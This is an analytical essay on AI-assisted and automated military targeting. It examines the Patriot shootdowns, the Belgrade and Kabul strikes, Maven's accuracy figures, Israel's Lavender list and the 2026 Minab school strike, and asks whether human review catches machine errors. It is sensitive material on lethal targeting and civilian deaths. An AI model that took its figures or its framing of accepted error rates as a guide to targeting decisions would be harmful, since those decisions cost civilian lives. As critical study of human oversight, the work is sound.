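The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't display. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The aircrew missed the fault because no warning appeared. This looks like an omission error, but it's hard to call it bias when they had no other sign that anything was wrong.

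All coalition aircraft could also be identified by an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But having them might not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode of the Tornado's transponder.

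The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

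US Central Command blamed the failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the five on the Patriot side included the rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible, because the crew could have correctly followed flawed rules.

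On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. The board's public summary indicates that the Patriot system had classified the F/A-18C as a ballistic missile.

The summary doesn't describe what the second crew did. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had an order to ready its launchers, but not to fire. He says the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If he is right, the crew never made a separate decision to attack.

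### Rare errors in a crowded sky

Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and certainly or probably destroyed each one. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly plane.

It shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But of the eleven targets in the Board's summary, nine were missiles and two, nearly a fifth, were friendly aircraft. Crews who saw a missile symbol needed to know how often the symbol was wrong under those conditions.

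The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that a working IFF reply would have stopped the computer from classifying the plane as a missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* therefore seems to go too far in suggesting that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown, although it acknowledges that other systems might have prevented it.

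The military already knew from many training exercises that this kind of IFF performed badly. The Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

*Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier Patriot failure, from the 1991 Gulf War, with a similar history. The computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a software patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The paper attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors, and uses the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns as further case studies for this argument. The argument is a useful correction to accounts that begin with the operator, since the people who choose a computer's classification criteria or leave a known fault in place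 may have years to consider their decisions.

### How the Army and the Navy used automation

In a 2017 analysis for CNAS, a Washington think tank, John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, attributes the 2003 shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. He mainly criticises the training. As Patriot took over more of the routine work, the Army treated operators as if they needed less expertise and taught them mostly through set drills with predictable answers. But operators still had to recognise when the system was wrong, which is harder than the routine work, and such drills do little to teach it.

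*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The Army ran Patriot largely automatically and expected crews to trust it. The Navy gave the captain and crew a more active part in deciding what Aegis should do. CSET concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into the way people work.

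This fits the British inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew did what the Army had taught them. But some of the difference in how the Army and Navy treated automation could reflect their different jobs. A Patriot battery facing a heavy missile attack may need to fire automatically to survive, whereas a cruiser in the Persian Gulf had to tell airliners from fighters every day.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, and CSET acknowledges that accidents remain possible even when efforts to reduce automation bias succeed. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Vincennes crew already had plenty of control, but they needed a screen that showed whether the plane was climbing and an IFF indicator that followed the aircraft they had selected. The investigation recommended exploring both changes.

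### The embassy in Belgrade

Reviewers can also fail when they have days to check a target. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, but the CIA had nominated it believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement.

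George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. Officers had a street address for the arms agency, but their maps did not show its building. One of them estimated its position by comparing addresses on nearby streets, a land-navigation technique taught to soldiers. It gives only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use it to choose an aim point for bombing. The real headquarters was about 300 metres from the embassy.

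Planners then searched several databases for embassies and other protected places near the target and found none. China had moved its embassy there in 1996, but the intelligence and military databases all still had the old address in another part of the city. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases.

The address estimate and the outdated databases were separate mistakes, and the attack would not have happened without both. If the databases had been correct, the search would have exposed the bad estimate. More reviewers would not have caught the error, because they would have searched the same records.

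One intelligence officer had seen information that placed the arms agency in another building nearby, and he phoned colleagues, including staff at the military task force in Naples, to question the target. He thought the targeted building might not be the agency's headquarters, but he didn't know it was an embassy. Only working-level staff heard his doubts, and the target remained on the list.

His calls were the closest thing in this case to an independent check. They failed because nobody had to resolve his doubt before the bomber could attack. A warning that a building may be the wrong one is also easier to put off than a warning that it is the Chinese embassy, but it should have been enough to pause the strike. The Chinese government did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. Tenet's account comes from the agency that nominated the target, though it is quite damaging to that agency.

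### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Crootof attributes the strike to confirmation bias in how the operators interpreted ambiguous information.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. They began following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and watched him by drone for about eight hours.

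Ahmadi drove around the city, picked up and dropped off colleagues, and stopped at places the analysts considered suspicious. Men loaded containers into his car. The analysts thought the containers might hold explosives, but his family and colleagues said they held water. An aid worker running errands could easily have done all this, so it was weak evidence of a plot.

Weak evidence can mislead people who already suspect someone. Suppose analysts think a car has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a bomb, and then see eight things that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to do. Their estimate should remain 1 per cent. If they wrongly treat each observation as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, and their estimate reaches about 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but people who watch for hours and make a small mistake about each new piece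 of evidence could also become more confident the longer they watch, without becoming more accurate.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported his findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns in which the people involved did not adequately share what they knew during the operation. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the missile launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, but a viewer looking for children could have seen it.

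The attack cell had been looking for a bomber, and nobody had the job of arguing that the driver was harmless. Among other changes, Said recommended having a red team present to challenge the attack cell's assumptions.

### Would less trust in the machine have helped?

The Patriot crew believed a wrong classification that the computer would probably have corrected if they had waited, so less trust in the system might well have saved the Tornado. The officers on the Vincennes needed to pay more attention to their consoles, which showed the right altitude, but they believed a colleague instead. A general warning about automation could have led them to pay even less attention to the consoles.

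The mistakes behind the Belgrade and Kabul attacks did not require AI. In Belgrade, reviewers trusted databases that wrongly showed no embassy at the target, and an AI system given the same databases would have had no record of it either. In Kabul, analysts had accurate video but misread it. Software could have traced every one of Ahmadi's stops correctly, but people would still have had to decide whether he was planning an attack or doing his job.

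## How often do fielded AI targeting systems err, and does human review catch it?

Software that tracked Ahmadi's car without error would have had perfect *detection accuracy*, the share of objects that a program finds and labels correctly. To estimate how often AI-assisted targeting leads it to attack the wrong people, an army also needs to know what share of its target nominations are wrong and what share of the wrong ones its reviewers approve.

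Officials and journalists have released a few detection figures, usually with little detail about the tests. The best-known figure for wrong target nominations comes from Gaza and is disputed. No armed force appears to have published how often human reviewers miss a fielded system's errors.

### What Maven's accuracy figures measured

The most widely repeated figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identified roughly 60 per cent of objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are for the models in use at that time, which engineers have since had about two years to retrain.

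The 60 per cent figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software found 60 of every 100 real trucks, or that 60 of every 100 labels it assigned were correct. False labels are the bigger danger to civilians because they can put a civilian site, such as a bus station, on the target list.

*Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, is the main public source on how Maven performed. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine.

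Suppose software with that false-detection rate scans 50 square kilometres containing 100 military trucks and finds 60 of them. It also makes 500 false detections, so only 60 of its 560 detections, or 11 per cent, are correct. If the same area held 1,000 trucks, the software would find 600, and 55 per cent of its detections would be correct. The false-detection rate and the 60 per cent detection rate come from different tests, so the example only illustrates how much the share of correct detections depends on the number of real targets in the area.

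The table gives other published results. The earliest comes from a Defense One article reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). The Somalia result comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book.

| Where | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 60% of objects correct after a few days, about 80% after just over a week | Deep Blue Horizon |
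| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success rate, with models that had reached 70% in Afghanistan | *Point, click, destroy* |

Maven's models did worse in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused problems. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian casualties, reports that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the desert's appearance. Maven's engineers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine, so no single number could describe Maven's accuracy even in one war.

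The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven, is more positive. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it says the programme has succeeded in improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may well be true for some objects in clear images, but the agency gives no figures.

There is also no published figure for how accurate analysts are with Maven's help. If the 60 and 84 per cent figures came from the same images and the mistakes were independent, at least one of the software and the analyst would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Bad weather probably causes both to make mistakes on the same images, which would lower that figure. When the two disagreed, the analyst would still have to know which answer was right.

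### A test with the wrong angle

The US Air Force program that Major General Simpson called "confidently wrong" was experimental, so its 25 per cent accuracy doesn't show how often fielded systems err. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Defense One article on his remarks, the program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell sharply when it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

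Mary Cummings, the engineer who studied Tomahawk retargeting, calls this kind of failure *brittleness*. It happens when training images come mostly from one angle or distance. A driverless-car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but the Air Force cannot easily get more pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

The program's stated confidence of 90 per cent matters more for human review than its accuracy does. A reviewer who took that figure literally would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 detections, but there were about 75. If an army had saved time by having people check only low-confidence detections, they would have seen very few of these mistakes.

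### What can twenty people check?

One claim is that twenty people with Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of two thousand. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former NGA director, has said the smaller team did better. Kahn and colleagues take the comparison from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University and describe the two thousand as support staff, which suggests that many of them weren't choosing or reviewing targets.

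The team's unit, the 18th Airborne Corps, developed its methods in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the subject of Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition*. In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on their own base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Later exercises were presumably harder. Exercise organisers know what is on the ground, so they could count the wrong target nominations and how many of them reviewers stopped, but the public claims are about staff numbers and speed.

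Whitworth has also said that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If twenty people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The two claims may not describe the same team on the same day, but it is hard to see how both could be true if people also searched for new photographs.

GZERO Media (2026) reports another estimate from an interview with Manson: the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The hourly figure includes dismissals, so it evidently measures something different from this daily figure for targets. Manson thinks the military is becoming less able to verify or cross-check its decisions as they speed up.

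Air Force experiments have compared people with AI on planning. In one, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to a Breaking Defense article reposted by ThreatBeat. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a later round, AI tools outperformed military personnel from three countries at a key part of planning. That is real progress, but a plan can be excellent even when its target is wrong, for example when a depot has since become a clinic.

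### The vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home. Drawing on Manson's book, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

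Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers returning from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, an accuracy test would count this detection as correct, because the software reported a vehicle and there was one. The error was deciding that the vehicle was a threat. Shabibi's account doesn't suggest that Maven made that judgement, and a commander during a raid had reason to worry about an approaching car. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, so he may have had few other ways to check who was in the car.

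Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because the car might have passed unnoticed without its detection. Better detection gives people more things to judge, and on a dark road during a raid they may have to judge them with almost no evidence.

### Lavender and Gospel

The only widely known estimate of how often a fielded system proposed the wrong people comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Vision of Humanity, drawing on press reports, describes two systems the Israeli military used there. Gospel selected and prioritised buildings and other structures. Lavender produced names of potential targets, and its database at one point held 37,000, mostly suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

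In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of the people it marked. They said the figure came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, after which the army allowed wide use of Lavender's list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

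The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on its list, or 3,700 people, as militants. That isn't a count of people wrongly killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The 10 per cent also measures only whether a person belonged to an armed group, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on correctly identified militants. If the people who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence as Lavender, they would have missed the errors in that intelligence, and the true rate would be higher.

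At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. According to +972's sources, the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man. It would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had no connection with Hamas.

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting in 2024 by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted under its rules of engagement.

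However, their explanation doesn't rule out 20-second reviews, because an officer whose commanders have already accepted one wrong name in ten has little reason to spend an hour looking for it. The denial conflicts more directly with the officers' account, and outsiders can't tell which is right without records of what analysts checked.

### When commanders accept a known error rate

When a system scores people by how closely they resemble known militants, someone has to choose the cutoff. In a hypothetical example, a strict cutoff marks 5,000 people, of whom 100 (2 per cent) are not militants. When the commander loosens the cutoff to get more targets, the system marks 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 (10 per cent) are not militants.

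The looser cutoff makes the list four times as long and produces twenty times as many mistakes. Of the 15,000 added names, 1,900 are wrong, or about one in eight. A commander who hears only that the whole list is "90 per cent accurate" will underestimate the error rate among the added names.

Everyone in this example could be free of automation bias. The commander may know exactly how accurate the list is and decide that the military gain justifies the mistakes. A reviewer who approves names quickly may be carrying out that decision. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval doesn't seem to have overrated the machine or his own role.

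Giving reviewers the true error rate would be one way to tell whether they approve names because they think the list is nearly perfect or because they are following a policy. Reviewers who had overestimated the list's accuracy should slow down and reject more names. Those following a policy would carry on as before, because their commanders had already taken the errors into account. Training might help reviewers who trust the list too much, but only a change of orders would make much difference to those following a policy.

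An accepted error rate can also lead to automation bias if it goes out of date. If the army measures 10 per cent in the first month and then loosens the cutoff, or if militants start swapping phones with their relatives, the real rate might rise to 25 per cent. Commanders who still quote the old figure would be relying on the system too much, even if they knew its accuracy when they approved it.

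In the experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were wary of software's recommendations, which fits the view that bias was not the main problem in Gaza. But answering a survey is very different from working through a list of thousands of names in wartime.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

According to Kraus, an officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer working through a long run of correct detections would do the same, so his superiors could tell whether he was reviewing carefully only if they knew what he did when a detection was wrong.

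The number of targets passed on has the same limitation. On its busiest day of support for Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps sent the Ukrainians 267 "points of interest", its term for possible targets, but there is no public count of how many were wrong. If Maven was making ten false detections per square kilometre, analysts must have been discarding many of them. That would be evidence that people catch errors, though perhaps mostly easy ones, such as the clouds that an early version labelled as flying school buses.

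In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders chose not to rely on it. She says the assurance that a human will always make the decision is "not sufficient", because it leaves out how long the person had to decide and whether they would doubt the machine before doubting themselves.

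Even the military may be unable to work out how often AI targeting systems erred in past strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said afterwards that computer vision had helped identify threats. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

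Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

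It isn't clear that anyone misidentified a target in this case. Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it, so the car may have been the intended target and the mistake may have been failing to notice him. An army that can't say which strikes used AI can't compare their error rate with that of other strikes. The NGA puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence, which suggests that strike records could carry a similar label.

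### Did civilian deaths rise when Maven reached Somalia?

Without such records, researchers can compare periods before and after the software arrived. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of Somalia by Namir Shabibi. The Intercept used the main finding as its title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Both versions also say there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

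Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. It entered the campaigns in Iraq and Syria the same month. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes it aided in those two countries is still classified.

The main difficulty is that the American rules for strikes in Somalia had changed nine months earlier. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the new rules lowered the threshold for drone strikes and let lower-ranking commanders authorise them. Each of these changes could increase civilian deaths even if software played no part.

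*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that the number of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018. If the risk to civilians per strike had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised civilian deaths by about a third. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said it was carrying out more strikes because its Somali partners had become better at gathering information and developing targets.

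Some of the documented harm came before Maven. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) examines strikes from 16 October, 12 November and 6 December 2017, the last around the time the software arrived. The Intercept (2019) reports that the November strike killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for that strike.

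Between March and December 2017, the new rules were in force and Maven had not yet arrived, so strikes from those months could in principle show the effect of the rules alone. But with only 35 strikes in the whole year, a single bad strike could reverse the result.

Maven also may not have affected operations as soon as it arrived. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that it became somewhat helpful only later. It is very unlikely to have caused deaths while it was disconnected.

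The result also depends on whose count researchers use. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), citing The Guardian, reports that AFRICOM has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia over its years of operations, while Airwars counts 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians. Experts told The Intercept that the looser rules may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, in which case the official toll could fall even as more civilians were killed.

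The Somalia evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI increased civilian deaths. Shabibi makes the weaker claim that there is no evidence of a reduction, which is a fair reply to people who promised one. But with so few strikes and a change of rules in the same year, a modest benefit from the software would probably not have been detectable either.

### The case that AI reduces harm

The best single piece of evidence that Maven could save civilians is a comparison on recorded video. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the software detected the man in less than a second when the Maven team later ran the same video through it.

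Forty seconds is long enough for a missile to hit, so faster detection could save lives. But the team tested the software on a video they already knew contained a shepherd. To learn whether it would help in ordinary use, they would also need to test it on many videos without one. If the software kept marking trees as people, as it did in Afghanistan in 2018, crews might have learned to ignore it by the time the shepherd appeared.

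According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. The US military carried out that strike without Maven. It is plausible that Maven would have helped in the last two minutes, when a child was visible in the video and a program that marks people might have drawn attention to the child. This is much less plausible for the previous eight hours, when analysts could see Ahmadi clearly but misunderstood what he was doing.

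A strike in Somalia may be a better example of what detection software could prevent. Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that the American task force mistook a woman and a child for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed. Software that reliably counted people, or distinguished children from adults, would have contradicted the analysts' mistaken identification.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study from the research organisation CNA, draws on thousands of incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia to work out how attacks came to harm civilians, and which of those problems AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. Software could compare the threat's location with the target's and warn the pilot. The study is good evidence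 that there are errors for AI to catch, but a review of past incidents can't show how many it would catch, or how many new errors it would add.

Another key member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". He also claimed that the machine can't be worse than a human. But by the Pentagon's figures, the machine was worse at identifying objects at that time, scoring 60 per cent against 84 per cent for humans. The Patriot shootdowns also showed that automated systems can attack friendly aircraft.

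A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that AI could save lives by spotting civilians whom humans miss, but he thinks its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes.

An increase in the number of attacks can outweigh a lower error rate. If an army attacks 1,000 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes 20 wrong attacks. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 5,000 targets, it makes 50. The army might have attacked some of the extra targets later anyway, in which case the software would only have brought those mistakes forward. Wrong attacks on targets that the army would otherwise have left alone are additional mistakes.

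## What went wrong in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of them was the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The site had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American target database still listed it as military.

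Most of what outsiders know about the error comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published it by late November, as far as press coverage shows. Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the investigation's findings in September, after speaking to more than two dozen current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises that account. CNN and the Associated Press also had anonymous sources, but some officials may have spoken to several news organisations, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were known to be independent.

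The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested that Iran had carried out the strike. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The military's own early damage assessments also indicated within a week that an American strike had hit the school, CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

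### How many people died

Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and has identified all of them by name. They include 123 children, none older than 13. At least 95 other people were injured. In April, Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, down from 168 in earlier Iranian reports. His figure includes 120 pupils and an unborn child.

Higher figures are still common. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Cohen cites Iranian state media for a total of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Other reports give 168 as state media's total death toll, so the figure of 182 may count some adults twice. The count by name is the most reliable, though it is a minimum.

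### How the school stayed in the target database

Satellite images are the strongest evidence in this case because outsiders can check them. In 2013 the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reports that the walls were finished in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find online, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

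At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. Officials told Bloomberg that the remarks went into a system not connected to the main target database. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that too few military and intelligence staff had learned of it (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

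A note that mentions new walls without saying "school" leaves the next reader to work out what the walls mean. Nobody has reported whether the analyst had permission to change the main entry or asked someone who did.

The main database is MIDB, the central store of target records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff described in 2018. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its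 entry.

The Decoder credits these details to the Los Angeles Times, which seems to have run a Bloomberg story, so they probably don't independently confirm Bloomberg's account. But they suggest the problem went well beyond one site. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

MARS might have alerted targeteers to the 2019 note if it had been ready. But engineers would have had to connect MARS to the analyst's tool, and somebody would still have had to act on the note.

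The reports about imagery are harder to reconcile. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That would date the imagery to about 2019, but commercial pictures already showed the walls and the football pitch by then. The age may be approximate, or the imagery may have been too coarse to show the markings. Or the markings may have been visible, but nobody recognised the building as a school. In that case, newer imagery might not have helped unless someone had also asked what the building was for.

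### From the database to the first day's strikes

Before the war, planners looked for targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. IRGC naval sites were high on their list. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

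One team working around the clock for five days would have had about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Several teams presumably worked at once, so they could have spent much longer on each target, but nobody has published how many teams there were. The officials said Maven cut some work on target lists to minutes, when it had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that the school was entered into Maven with its old military label and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

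Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. According to The New Indian Express, officials familiar with the investigation said confidence in the military label remained high throughout. If all the reviewers relied on the same entry, their agreement added little evidence that the label was correct, and the mistake was a common-cause error of the kind described earlier.

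It is unclear whether the target went through vetting, the optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but none of the reports establishes that it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. If vetting did take place, it failed to identify the school, even though the school had a website.

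Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. A command could order more vetting and still lack the people to do it well.

The no-strike list offered little protection either. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Bryant was speaking about the list in general, and it is unclear from the article whether the school was ever on it.

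Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review was not required, but officials told Bloomberg that one could have reduced the risk.

It's hard to know how much the full team would have helped. Ten people splitting 1,000 targets would have had 100 each to review in a few days, so they would have had to concentrate on the sites that looked risky. A building recorded as part of a naval base might not have looked risky. But these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, so they start from different evidence than a targeteer who opens the target folder. A reviewer looking for schools in Minab could have found this one without doubting the military record.

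The attack came on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers had already heard about the bombing in Tehran and were phoning parents to come and collect their children. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the school compound. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself, but found that the attack struck at least five buildings in the wider compound. Based on these accounts, the missiles probably hit the building the planners had chosen, as the bombs did in Belgrade.

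### Did human-maintained data fail without any help from AI?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the earliest detailed explanation. It cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the large human workforce that gathers intelligence and studies satellite photographs to build target lists years ahead of a possible war.

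On this account, the base was a deliberate target from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, so it had little to do with a fixed site already on the list. Albergotti adds that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The later reports about the database strongly support the first half of this explanation. People created the old label and failed to correct it. The Belgrade bombing also shows that an outdated record can lead to such an attack without any AI.

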